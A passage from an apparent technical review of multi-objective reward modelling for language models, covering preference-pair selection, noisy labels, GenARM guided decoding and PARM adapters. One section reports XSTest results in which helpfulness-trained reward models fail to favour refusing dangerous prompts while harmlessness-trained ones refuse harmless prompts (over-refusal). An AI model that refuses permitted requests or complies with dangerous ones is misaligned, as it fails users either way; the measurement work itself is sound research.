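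This can be useful when the sum is the goal. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers users of different types and collects one label from each type for every pair. It shows that a loss based only on unanimous pairs is consistent, meaning that with enough data it leads to the right model for the population, but this loss discards all the other pairs. To use more of the data, the paper suggests instead training a reward model for each type, averaging their rewards and relabelling the pairs with the result. Like *GenARM*, this alternative keeps the preferences separate during reward training and combines them afterwards.

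*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that a dataset containing only pairs on which all dimensions agree has no examples of real trade-offs, so a method trained on it can't recover the full range of compromises. The objection also applies to PARM and UniARM. Each uses one network for all dimensions, so gradients from different dimensions can conflict, but both methods still need examples where changing the preference vector should change the choice.

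However, two dimensions can disagree about a pair without conflicting overall. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measured how often two reward models put a pair of responses in the same order. On dialogue they systematically disagreed, while on summaries of Reddit posts they agreed close to half the time, as they would if the two rewards were unrelated. When rewards are unrelated, about a quarter of responses are above the median on both, so a generator can improve on one without getting worse on the other. In this case, an agreement filter would discard half the data even though the dimensions hardly conflict.

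### Agreement becomes rare with many dimensions

Fewer pairs meet the reward consistency requirement as the number of dimensions grows. In *STAGE*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to apply it to 15 dimensions, including accuracy, candour, creativity and step-by-step explanation. They sampled 16 responses for each of 20,000 prompts and required the preferred response to be at least as good as the rejected one on all 15 dimensions. This requirement and their other sampling constraints left fewer than 2,000 training examples.

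If the 15 dimensions were independent and ties impossible, only one pair in 16,384 would have the same winner on every dimension. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, so about 0.7% of prompts, or 146 of the 20,000, would yield a usable pair. Real dimensions overlap and the rule allowed ties, so more pairs should survive, but probably still a small minority. Drawing more responses works better with few dimensions. Xu, Tong and colleagues tried up to four dimensions, and the share of prompts without a consistent pair fell as the number of responses grew.

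*STAGE* reports benchmark results for a baseline called "RCS-adapted", but they provide little evidence about Reward Consistency Sampling because Tong and colleagues dropped the filter to get back to 20,000 examples. They instead paired answers from a 235-billion-parameter model, always as the preferred response, with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

### Difficult pairs

Another approach ranks pairs by difficulty. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use a DPO-trained language model to compute the gap between its implicit rewards for the preferred and the rejected response. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps and train a different model on them. They argue that pairs with large gaps have almost no weight in DPO training. The weight σ(−gap) is 0.007 for a gap of 5, compared with 0.5 for a gap of 0. However,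 these weights are computed from the selecting model, and different pairs may be difficult for the new model.

One test trained response-level reward models from Gemma 2 2B on four datasets and measured their accuracy on RewardBench. The table also includes a competing method, SDPO, which favours pairs with large margins and low uncertainty:

| Dataset | Smallest gaps, 10% | Large margins, 10% | Random 10% | Full set |
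|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 73.1% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

Training on pairs with small gaps beat training on randomly chosen pairs on all four datasets, by 1.3 to 4.0 points, but training on the full set did better still on three of them. Across all subject areas and totals, the selected pairs beat the full set in 11 of 20 comparisons (55%), below the 67.5% stated in the paper's text. The nearly opposite rule, choosing pairs with large margins, also beat random choice on every dataset, so difficulty can't be the only thing that makes a pair useful.

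The totals hide a loss on reasoning. For all four datasets, models trained on the selected pairs did worse on reasoning than models trained on the full set, and for three they also did worse than models trained on a random sample. With Skywork, using the selected pairs instead of the full set lowered reasoning accuracy from 83.5% to 61.4% and raised accuracy on difficult chat questions from 68.9% to 77.9%. This would be a poor tradeoff for an ARM meant to score correctness.

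In a second test, Qi and colleagues trained a generator with DPO. Training on the selected 10% of pairs beat training on the full set in seven of eight comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. A random 10% also beat the full set in four of them, so part of the gain seems to come from training on less data. On Skywork, selection and training together took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full set.

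An ARM might tolerate such heavy selection less well than these models, since its token scores depend on regularities across many pairs.

### Difficult pairs and wrong labels

Qi and colleagues select the 10% of pairs with the smallest signed gaps, so a pair with a gap of −4 comes before one with a gap of 0.1. A negative gap means that the selecting model scores the losing response higher, contradicting the label. If more than 10% of all pairs have negative gaps, every selected pair has one.

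Some of these labels will be wrong. Suppose 10% of the labels in the dataset are wrong, and the selecting model identifies the truly better response 80% of the time, whether or not the label is right. The model's choice will differ from the label on 18% of pairs because the model is wrong, and on another 8% because the label is wrong. Wrong labels therefore make up 31% of the pairs where the two differ, about three times their share of the whole dataset. Given the accuracies in the table, most of the selected labels must have been informative, but the method would be riskier on noisier data.

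Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, treat such cases as likely errors. Their method, SelectiveRM, scores single responses instead of pairs. It matches each labelled example (x, r) with a prediction r̂′ that the reward model makes for an example x′, at a cost of

(distance between x and x′)² + loss(r, r̂′)

Here x includes both the prompt and the response, and distance is measured between vectors from a frozen language model. A match is good if the texts are similar and the prediction fits the label. The program finds the best set of matches but has to match only a fraction κ of the data. It leaves out the examples that are hardest to match well, which tend to be those whose labels contradict the predictions for similar text, and the reward model trains on the rest. In the experiments, the best κ was roughly one minus the share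 of wrong labels.

To test the method, Pan and colleagues turned ratings from three datasets into good-or-bad labels, deliberately flipped some of them, and trained small networks on frozen language-model representations. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the method reduced mean squared error on clean test labels from 0.089 with ordinary training to 0.057, compared with 0.062 for the best competing method for noisy labels. This test favours the method, because annotators' real mistakes often follow a pattern. If many annotators prefer confident wrong answers, similar examples will be mislabelled in the same way, and the method will keep those labels.

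The same paper uses a standard error-detection program to estimate the share of wrong labels in public datasets, and reports 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP. The last two figures are probably too high. HH-RLHF has no ratings, and the program seems to have treated each response in its roughly 160,000 pairs separately, since the paper counts 321,600 examples. A good answer that lost to an excellent one would then look like an error.

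For an ARM, one would first have to define the distance between two pairs. Judging labels against similar examples also carries a risk specific to preference dimensions, because a helpfulness label that favours a detailed but dangerous answer may contradict most similar examples and still be correct. Such examples are the kind that separate helpfulness from harmlessness.

### Pairs relevant to a dimension

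A pair can have a correct label and still be of little use for a dimension, such as a humour label on two answers about a tax form. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, offer a way to measure relevance inside an existing reward model. For each of six dimensions, they group example responses by label, for instance into harmful and harmless ones, and compute the centre c of each group's hidden states. The distance from a new response to a centre is

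d = ‖h − c‖

where h is the response's hidden state at the last token. They interpret a small distance as a sign that the reward depends strongly on that dimension.

These distances could help select training pairs for each dimension. For harmlessness, it would be better to look for pairs with one response near the harmful centre and the other near the harmless one than to keep any pair that lies close to the centres. Two harmless answers can both lie near the harmless centre and provide no information about harmlessness.

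Huo and colleagues report that the distances indicate how far to trust a reward, and that using them improved a trained language model's win rate on AlpacaEval by 5.2 points. These results concern other uses of the method, so they don't establish that training an ARM on pairs chosen by distance would make it better. The centres may reflect topic as well as quality, because the harmlessness examples come from PKU-SafeRLHF and those for the other five dimensions come from HelpSteer, a general dataset. A response might be near a harmlessness centre merely because the prompt is about weapons.

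*STAGE* uses a simpler test of relevance. A language model reads each prompt and lists which of the 15 dimensions the prompt could reveal differences on. A mathematics question, for example, can't test ethical compliance. *STAGE* then samples prompts so that each dimension has a similar number of relevant ones. Tong and colleagues used these prompts for reinforcement learning and didn't test the selection separately. The same selection would suit ARMs, since it removes uninformative labels without removing disagreements.

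When labels are expensive, pairs can be chosen before they are labelled. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) selects each pair together with a dimension to label, so annotators might judge one pair only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness. It estimates how much each label would change the model and measures novelty separately for each dimension. The paper trains a generator with DPO, but separate ARMs could use such data directly, because each needs labels only for its own dimension.

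### Training on part of a response

Selection can also apply to the tokens within a pair. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which found low log probabilities at the start of responses, cuts both responses to the length of the shorter one before training and reports that this improves generators trained with DPO and SimPO. TBPO also ignores the end of the longer response, and it still outperformed DPO.

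These results suggest that much of the preference signal comes early, and Nikulkov's results on first halves support this more directly. But the opening may not have caused the judge's choice, since a clear and competent first paragraph may only predict a good ending.

An ARM can train on truncated responses without any change to its loss, because the token scores up to any point sum to the log probability of the partial response. Truncation would also give the opening more influence. The first 10 tokens make up 5% of a 200-token response, but 25% if the response is cut to 40 tokens. This could help because guidance affects the outcome most at the start of a response.

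The best place to truncate responses probably depends on the dimension. A refusal is usually recognisable from its first few words, so truncation might do little harm to a harmlessness ARM. A correctness ARM would lose the last line of a calculation, where the decisive error may be. Truncation also removes the end marker of the longer response, which leaves less training data on when a response should stop.

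## Combining separately trained reward models during generation

Once a developer has an ARM for each preference dimension, GenARM combines them with the base model one token at a time.

### The sampling rule

At each step, the base model and every ARM process the prompt and the text so far, and each computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The generating program combines these probabilities:

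π_decode(y_t | x, y_<t) ∝ π_base(y_t | x, y_<t) · Π_i π_i(y_t | x, y_<t)^(α_i/β)

Here π_i is the ARM for dimension i and α_i is that dimension's weight. The sign ∝ means the program divides the products by their sum to turn them back into probabilities. It then draws a token, appends it and repeats.

Suppose a user makes a borderline request and only three opening words are possible. With β = 1 and invented probabilities, the rule gives:

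| Opening | Base model | Helpfulness ARM | Harmlessness ARM | Result, α = (0.5, 0.5) | Result, α = (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Sorry | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| However | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The multiplication makes sense only if all the models share a vocabulary, so that each entry stands for the same token in all of them. Models from the first two LLaMA generations have the same 32,000 tokens, so a small one can guide a large one. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so an ARM built on LLaMA-7B can't guide it, and the developer would have to train a new ARM on a small model with the new vocabulary.

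### Why the rule misses the target distribution

The target distribution multiplies the base probability of a whole response by exp(r/β) and divides once, by Z(x). GenARM divides at every token, by a sum that depends on the text so far. With a single ARM π_r, that sum is

C(prefix) = Σ_v π_base(v | prefix) · π_r(v | prefix)^(1/β), over all tokens v

Two responses to the same prompt pass through different prefixes, so GenARM divides their probabilities by different amounts.

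The two-token responses from earlier, with rewards of 2, 0, 1 and 1, show the effect when β = 1 and an ARM has learned these rewards exactly. The base model starts with a or b equally often. It follows a with a only 10% of the time and follows b with either token equally often.

| Response | Base model | exp(reward) | Target | GenARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.05 | 7.39 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| ab | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
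| ba | 0.25 | 2.72 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| bb | 0.25 | 2.72 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The target starts with `a` about 38% of the time, compared with about 61% for GenARM. The ARM favours `a` because `aa` has the highest reward, but this base model seldom generates `aa`. It usually generates `b` after `a`, and `ab` is the worst of the four responses. GenARM chooses the second token correctly because there are no later tokens for it to ignore.

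The target maximises average reward minus the KL penalty. On this objective, the unguided base model scores 0.60, GenARM 0.67 and the target 0.78, so GenARM achieves about 39% of the possible improvement. The example is deliberately unfavourable to GenARM, which would lose less with a base model that continued both openings as the ARM predicts.

Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* that the exact probability of a token includes a factor the sampler omits, called the future correction. This factor is the sum of the base probability times exp(score/β) over every possible continuation. In the example, it is 0.195 after a and 0.5 after b. Multiplying the sampler's 0.61 and 0.39 by these factors and rescaling gives the target's 38% for a. Their token reward comes from comparing a prompt announcing excellent reasoning with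 one announcing wrong reasoning, but the proof works for any reward that is a sum over tokens. Computing the factor exactly is as hard as computing Z(x).

Rashid and colleagues describe the same error differently, for reward models trained on partial responses. They show that the next-token distribution is proportional to a ratio of two optimal policies, one for texts of i tokens and the other for texts of i − 1 tokens. These policies are generally inconsistent with each other. In the example, the optimal policy starts with "a" 61% of the time for one-token texts and 38% of the time for two-token texts, but GenARM always chooses the first token as if the text ended there.

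This qualifies the claim in *GenARM* that an ARM can guide a frozen model towards any distribution that an ordinary reward model can reach. The expressiveness theorem concerns the target distribution over whole responses, not the output of the token-by-token sampler. For any given target, some ARM would make the sampler exact, but the training loss isn't designed to find it. In the example, that ARM would assign `a` a probability of 0.38 as the first token. It would then predict that judges choose `aa` over `ba` about half the time, whereas the true rewards imply 73%.

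DPO's log ratio avoids the problem when its reference is the base model and both use the same β, because the base probability then cancels the reference probability and the product is the DPO-trained model. The ARM isn't tied to a particular base model, but this also means its token scores can't account for how the base model in use tends to continue a text.

GenARM's experiments don't measure this error. Tan and colleagues give an upper limit for token-by-token sampling, which in the notation used here is (r_max/β) · T(T − 1)/2, where r_max is the largest absolute token reward and T is the length in tokens. For 128 tokens and r_max/β = 0.01, the limit is about 81, which is uninformative because the distance it bounds can never exceed 1.

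Temperature provides more useful evidence. If the ARM were identical to the base model, GenARM's rule would raise each next-token probability to the power 1 + 1/β, which is ordinary low-temperature sampling. The whole-response counterpart raises the probability of the complete response to that power, and a search method called power sampling approximates it. On 500 competition mathematics problems, Tan and colleagues report these accuracies:

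| Model | Low-temperature sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 34.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 63.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 43.6% | 43.0% |

The difference ranges from 0 to 12 points. Some of it may come from power sampling's extra computation, and a bad early choice probably does more harm in mathematics than in conversation.

One remedy is sequential Monte Carlo, which *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu et al., 2026) applies to reward-guided generation. The program writes several partial responses at once, gives each a weight, and regularly copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. For GenARM, the weight would be the sum C that the rule normally discards. In the example, 61% of the partial responses start with *a*, and weights of 0.195 for these and 0.5 for the rest reduce that share to 38%. Each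 answer takes several responses' worth of computation, so GenARM loses much of its speed.

### Results on a single preference

Xu and colleagues first tested GenARM with one ARM for overall preference. The base model was LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, and the ARM started from the same model. Each method wrote up to 128 tokens for each of 300 test prompts, and GPT-4 compared the results. The scores count a tie as half a win, and the times are for 128 tokens on one graphics card:

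| Opponent | GenARM's score | Opponent's generation time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.4% | Not timed |
| CARDS | 57.3% | 87.09 s |
| Transfer-Q | 69.2% | 130.53 s |
| ARGS | 69.4% | 7.74 s |

GenARM took 7.28 seconds. The three slower methods, ARGS, CARDS and Transfer-Q, all apply a response-level reward model to unfinished text. CARDS generates and selects short segments. Transfer-Q, the look-ahead method from the earlier timing, tries ten candidates for each token.

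The 51.4% result against DPO is indistinguishable from 50%, because the standard error with 300 prompts is about 2.8 percentage points. The paper's ±0.35 is too small to include this uncertainty. GenARM also needs two 7-billion-parameter models to match one DPO-trained model of that size, so DPO takes less compute to run for a single fixed preference.

These comparisons don't control for sharpening. Before any preference training, this ARM equals the base model, so guidance with β = 1 would be the same as sampling from the base model at a temperature of 0.5. Some of GenARM's gain could come from sharpening instead of from preferences.

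Indirect evidence suggests that sharpening is not the main cause. *LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared its guidance method with GenARM and with greedy search, which always takes the base model's most probable token. The method scored 93.0% against greedy search and 62.1% against GenARM, so GenARM is presumably much better than greedy search.

*LLMdoctor* also gets token rewards by contrasting prompts. It measures how much each token's log probability under the base model differs between instructions to give good answers and instructions to give bad ones, and it uses the human label only to set the reward's sign. A small model trained on these rewards then guides the base model by almost the same multiplication rule as GenARM. The 62.1% result is a clear win, but it comes from the same LLaMA-7B base model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

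The paper's other figures provide little further evidence that GenARM's results replicate. The paper reports 52.3% for GenARM against DPO and 70.5% against ARGS, and its results differ from those in the GenARM paper by about 1.1 points or less on all seven comparisons the two papers share. Results from independent samples of 300 prompts would normally differ by more, so the papers may have used some of the same generated responses.

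Shen and colleagues also tracked how strongly each method separated the next token of a preferred response from a plausible alternative. For both GenARM and DPO, the separation started low and grew as the response got longer. This agrees with the earlier evidence that models trained on whole responses learn least about the opening tokens.

### Small reward models guiding large base models

The case for GenARM is stronger when the base model is too large to train. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter ARM on UltraFeedback and used it to guide Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which had been trained on example answers but not on preference data. They compared the guided models with the publicly released DPO versions, using the unguided 7B model as the baseline for both. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, GenARM beat DPO at 7B and nearly matched it at 13B. At 70B,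 it recovered more than 70% of the improvement from DPO training.

Against GPT-4's answers, GenARM recovered over 60% of the 70B improvement in length-controlled win rate and 50% in raw win rate. Picking the best of 16 complete responses (best-of-16) had a higher length-controlled win rate than both GenARM and the 70B DPO model, but a lower raw win rate than GenARM. Xu and colleagues argue that the length correction favours best-of-16 because its answers are much shorter than GPT-4's, and they note that GenARM won the direct comparisons at every size, with and without the correction.

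GenARM needs less computation than best-of-16, which requires the base model to generate 16 times as much. Guiding a 70B model with a 7B ARM adds only about a tenth to the computation for each token. GenARM's advantage in quality depends on which method it is compared with.

The ARM's reward is a log probability, so it includes whatever the small model learned before preference training, including errors. Suppose the 70B model gives the right year a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3, while the 7B ARM gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With β = 1, the guided model picks the right year only 37% of the time. If preference training hadn't changed the small model's probabilities for the two years, a reward equal to the log ratio of its probabilities after and before that training would be zero for both and leave the 70B model's 0.7 unchanged.

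Shen and colleagues prove that as the guidance strength 1/β grows without limit, the guided model picks only the tokens that the ARM ranks highest, and the base model only breaks ties. For example, if the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the ARM gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the guided model gives the first token a probability of 0.86 at strength 1, 0.54 at strength 5 and 0.14 at strength 10.

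They conclude that the small model's abilities cap the performance of methods like GenARM. The theorem supports this only in the limit, and GenARM improved the 70B model at a strength of 1. The theorem also depends only on the multiplication rule, so it applies equally to *LLMdoctor*. In that paper, a 7B model guided the 70B base model to a length-controlled win rate of 82.5%, compared with 82.0% for DPO.

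### Two dimensions and the problem of scale

Xu and colleagues trained two ARMs from Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and used both to guide Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with the unguided model's on 500 prompts, judging the two dimensions separately. The baselines were Rewarded Soups, which trains a DPO model for each dimension and averages the models' parameters, and multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains a new language model for every weighting of the dimensions. GenARM achieved better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups and was comparable to reinforcement learning, without retraining for each weighting. The reinforcement learning baseline used existing response-level reward models from another project, so differences in reward data may have affected that comparison.

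The same two ARMs also guided Alpaca-65B. That test had no competing method, because training the baselines at 65B was beyond the researchers' resources.

The weights in these experiments were less simple than the sampling rule suggests. Xu and colleagues trained the helpfulness ARM with β_r = 0.5 and the harmlessness ARM with β_r = 0.01. They then chose the exponents w = α/β to satisfy

w_helpful + 0.2 · w_harmless = 1

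and varied w_helpful from 0 to 1. The harmlessness exponent therefore ran from 5 down to 0. Halfway along, the exponents were 0.5 and 2.5. The total guidance strength also changed, from 1 at the helpful end to 5 at the harmless end, so moving along the curve altered both the balance and the distance from the base model.

Xu and colleagues gave the helpfulness ARM an exponent one-fifth as large as the harmlessness ARM's, but the training scales suggest a correction in the opposite direction. With a perfect fit, a Bradley–Terry reward gap of 1 appears as a log-probability gap of 2 in the helpfulness ARM and 100 in the harmlessness ARM. If the two dimensions disagreed about a token by equal amounts, helpfulness would need 98% of the weight to balance harmlessness. Putting both ARMs on the Bradley–Terry scale would require exponents of α_i · β_r,i/β, and equal weights would then give the helpfulness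 ARM an exponent 50 times as large as the harmlessness ARM's.

The paper doesn't derive the factor of 0.2. The most likely explanation is that one epoch of training left the harmlessness ARM far from the extreme probabilities that β_r = 0.01 implies in theory. Whatever the reason, a developer can't calculate the exponents from the training scales, and reward models with equal weights won't necessarily influence the output equally.

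This complicates a later test by Lin and colleagues, who also used Alpaca models and PKU-SafeRLHF-10K but scored the text with oracle reward models. They trained both ARMs with β_r = 0.01, set β = 1, and used weights that summed to one. They compared GenARM with Rewarded Soups and with MOD, which trains a DPO model for each dimension and combines the models' predictions for each token. With Alpaca-65B, they used a variant of MOD in which small DPO models guide the large model.

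The table reports hypervolume (HV) and mean inner product (MIP). HV is the size of the region of reward combinations that a method's results match or beat. MIP is the average inner product of the requested weights and the rewards obtained. Researchers take a higher MIP to mean that the text follows the weights more closely.

| Base model | Method | HV | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Rewarded Soups | 69.8 | 1.40 |
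| Alpaca-7B | MOD | 90.0 | 2.15 |
| Alpaca-7B | GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 |
| Alpaca-65B | MOD, small models guiding | 96.6 | 2.94 |
| Alpaca-65B | GenARM | 114.8 | 1.81 |

GenARM reached the best range of trade-offs among these methods but followed the requested weights least closely, and its results fell into clusters with gaps between them. Lin and colleagues attribute this to training the ARMs separately, which can make their scores conflict.

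Small exponents are another possible cause. The harmlessness ARMs in the two papers had the same starting model, dataset, training scale and learning rate, but Xu and colleagues used exponents of up to 5, while Lin and colleagues stopped at 1. If this ARM needs a large exponent to take full effect, a user who asked for complete harmlessness in the later test got only a fifth of the maximum guidance used in the earlier one. The results would then bunch together even if the two ARMs didn't conflict.

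A fairer test would first calibrate the ARMs. For example, one could guide the base model with each ARM alone, find the exponent at which the text reaches a chosen KL divergence from the base model, and then scale those exponents by the preference weights. This requires generating some text on a validation set but no retraining.

### Newer base models and decoding methods

LLaMA-7B, Alpaca and Tulu 2 all date from 2023, and the versions used as base models had no preference training, which left plenty of room for improvement. Current models have usually had a lot of preference training. Another experiment by Lin and colleagues comes closest to testing such a model. In it, three 1.1-billion-parameter ARMs, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, guided LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which its developer had already trained on human preferences. GenARM scored only slightly higher than the MOD variant, with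 an HV of 44.4 against 42.9 and an MIP of 0.93 against 0.92. The comparison omits the unguided model, so it doesn't show whether guidance helped.

Later papers with newer base models mostly test other designs. In *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Gemma3-4B. Their method repeatedly generates complete responses with small random changes to the hidden states and shifts later changes towards those that scored well. They list GenARM among the methods that need extra training, but of these they tested only RE-Control, which they consider the closest to their own. ARGS got a lower average reward than best-of-1,024 in all 12 of their settings. They attribute this to ARGS applying a response-level model to single tokens. Best-of-1,024 also used far more computation, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an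 ARM would do.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, use GenARM as a baseline on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. They argue that token-level guidance becomes unreliable in long responses because it is harder to tell which early choices led to a good result. Their method generates several drafts, keeps the parts that score well, such as a well-translated sentence or a fixed bug, and uses them to guide the next round of drafts. The future correction gives their argument some support, because it covers more tokens in a longer response, so GenARM can ignore more future reward at the first token. GenARM's single-preference test on HH-RLHF stopped at 128 tokens, where this problem is comparatively small.

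## Training one reward model for all preference weightings

GenARM needs one ARM for each preference dimension, so guidance with three dimensions runs three extra models at every token. A single model trained on all the labels would take less compute. How well this works depends on whether the model receives the preference vector as an input.

### Mixing labels without a preference vector

Suppose every pair in a dataset has a helpfulness label and a harmlessness label, and a developer pools them. A pair with conflicting labels then occurs twice, with a different winner each time. If m is the model's scaled margin, the two loss terms add up to −log σ(m) − log σ(−m), which is lowest at m = 0. The model therefore learns to give both responses the same reward in exactly those pairs that distinguish helpfulness from harmlessness.

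In HH-RLHF the two kinds of label belong to different conversations, so the prompt itself gives a clue about which kind applies. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used this dataset to train 54 response-level reward models. They started from six language models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and trained each on helpfulness pairs, on harmlessness pairs and on both, with three random seeds. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs of the kind each model was trained on:

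| Language model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |

Mixing lowered performance by about four points on average. In the SmolLM2 family the drop shrank from six points to one as the models grew, which suggests that larger networks have enough capacity for both dimensions. GPT-2 large doesn't fit this pattern, though its results varied a lot between seeds.

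Mixed training also taught the models something about when to refuse. XSTest is a benchmark with dangerous prompts that a model should refuse and harmless prompts that only sound alarming. The harmlessness models scored 98.7% on the dangerous prompts and 5.8% on the harmless ones, the helpfulness models scored 11.5% and 91.4%, and the mixed models scored 86.1% and 63.9%. The mixed models' average over the two kinds of prompt was 75%, compared with about 52% for each of the other two groups.

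Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise a less favourable measure, which they call behavioural retention. Of the responses that at least one specialist scored correctly, the mixed model scored 57% correctly on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. These figures overstate the damage, because when two specialists always disagree about a two-way choice, one is always right, even if both are guessing. Retention then equals the mixed model's accuracy.

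To find out where the interference arises, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation in each specialist. The two selections overlapped by about 50% (shared neurons as a percentage of all selected neurons), compared with 30% for random selections from the same layers. Setting the shared neurons to zero in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons selected in only one specialist lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

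They then copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. A score of +1 means both copies moved accuracy in the same direction, and −1 means they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09. The evidence for conflict inside shared neurons therefore comes mainly from the harmlessness tasks. These models also had value layers and were fully fine-tuned, so an ARM might behave differently.

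### How PARM feeds the preference vector into the weights

PARM (Lin et al., ICML 2025) uses a single ARM whose weights depend on the preference vector α. Recomputing billions of weights for every α would be impractical, so PARM changes them through a small add-on called an adapter.

The adapter builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. LoRA freezes a weight matrix θ₀ with m rows and n columns and learns a correction to it:

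θ = θ₀ + s · B A

B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and s is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix.

PARM puts an r × r matrix between the two factors and lets it depend on the preference vector:

θ(α) = θ₀ + s · B W(α) A

Lin and colleagues split this correction into a part for features useful on every dimension and a part that varies with the preferences:

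B W(α) A = B₁ W₁ A₁ + B₂ W₂(α) A₂

In PARM's experiments, both parts have rank 4. A linear layer computes the 16 entries of W₂(α) from the preference vector. With two dimensions, W₂(α) = α₁M₁ + α₂M₂, where M₁ and M₂ are learned 4 × 4 matrices. As α changes, the model's weights move along a straight line, as they do in Rewarded Soups, but Rewarded Soups trains only the two ends of the line, while PARM also trains at points in between.

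Lin and colleagues prove that for fixed B and A, the products BWA span a space of r² dimensions, compared with r for ordinary LoRA, and conclude that their form is more expressive. The extra matrix W helps when the same B and A serve many preference vectors, because it can combine the columns of B with the rows of A differently for each one. For any single preference vector, BWA is no more expressive than ordinary LoRA, because multiplying B by W in advance gives an ordinary LoRA correction of the same rank.

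### The training loop

Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a preference vector α at random.
2. Compute the adapter weights, and hence θ(α).
3. For each dimension i, draw a batch of pairs from its dataset D_i and compute the ARM loss.
4. Multiply each loss by α_i and add the results.
5. Update the adapter by gradient descent, leaving θ₀ frozen.

With α = (0.3, 0.7) and batch losses of 0.60 for helpfulness and 0.50 for harmlessness, the total loss is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.53. The next iteration draws another α, so the adapter gradually learns a range of weightings.

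To generate text, the program computes θ(α) once for the user's preference vector and guides the base model with the resulting ARM. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a user asks how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. The guided model lists methods when all the weight is on helpfulness. With equal weights, it recommends accurate claims, good documentation and legal advice, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it tells the user not to commit fraud.

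### What the weighted loss teaches

The weighted loss doesn't quite teach the weighted sum of rewards that a preference vector is supposed to represent. Suppose judges prefer the first of two responses with probability p₁ on helpfulness and p₂ on harmlessness. The weighted loss is lowest when

σ(m) = α₁p₁ + α₂p₂

so PARM learns an average of label probabilities. Say the first response's reward is 6 points higher on helpfulness and 2 points lower on harmlessness, and α = (0.3, 0.7). The weighted sum of the gaps is 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.4, which favours the first response. But the label probabilities are 0.998 and 0.119, and their weighted average is 0.38, which favours the second. Beyond a few points, a larger gap hardly changes a probability, so a very strong advantage on one dimension counts for too little.

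Labels from an oracle reward model make this worse because they always favour the higher score. Then p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 for every pair of this kind, and the best margin is log(α₁/α₂) whatever the gaps are. A real network generalises from similar pairs and may recover some of the lost information. GenARM avoids this problem because each ARM learns its own reward before the sampler adds the rewards together.

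### Trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

A solution is Pareto-optimal if no other solution is better on one dimension without being worse on another. These solutions together form the Pareto front. Lin and colleagues aim to approximate the whole front with one model, but minimising a weighted sum can miss parts of it.

Suppose only three reward models are possible, with helpfulness and harmlessness losses of (0.2, 1.0), (1.0, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.7). The third is a compromise, and neither of the others beats it on both dimensions. But with equal weights, the weighted totals are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, and with unequal weights, one of the first two models has a total below 0.6. The compromise is therefore not optimal for any preference vector. If its losses were (0.5, 0.5), it would have the lowest total whenever the helpfulness weight was between 0.375 and 0.625.

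*Which Preferences to Train On?* uses the standard term "supported" for trade-offs that a weighted sum can reach. The others lie in non-convex parts of the Pareto front. The paper also notes a weakness at the extreme weightings, where a dimension with zero weight can get worse without affecting the weighted sum.

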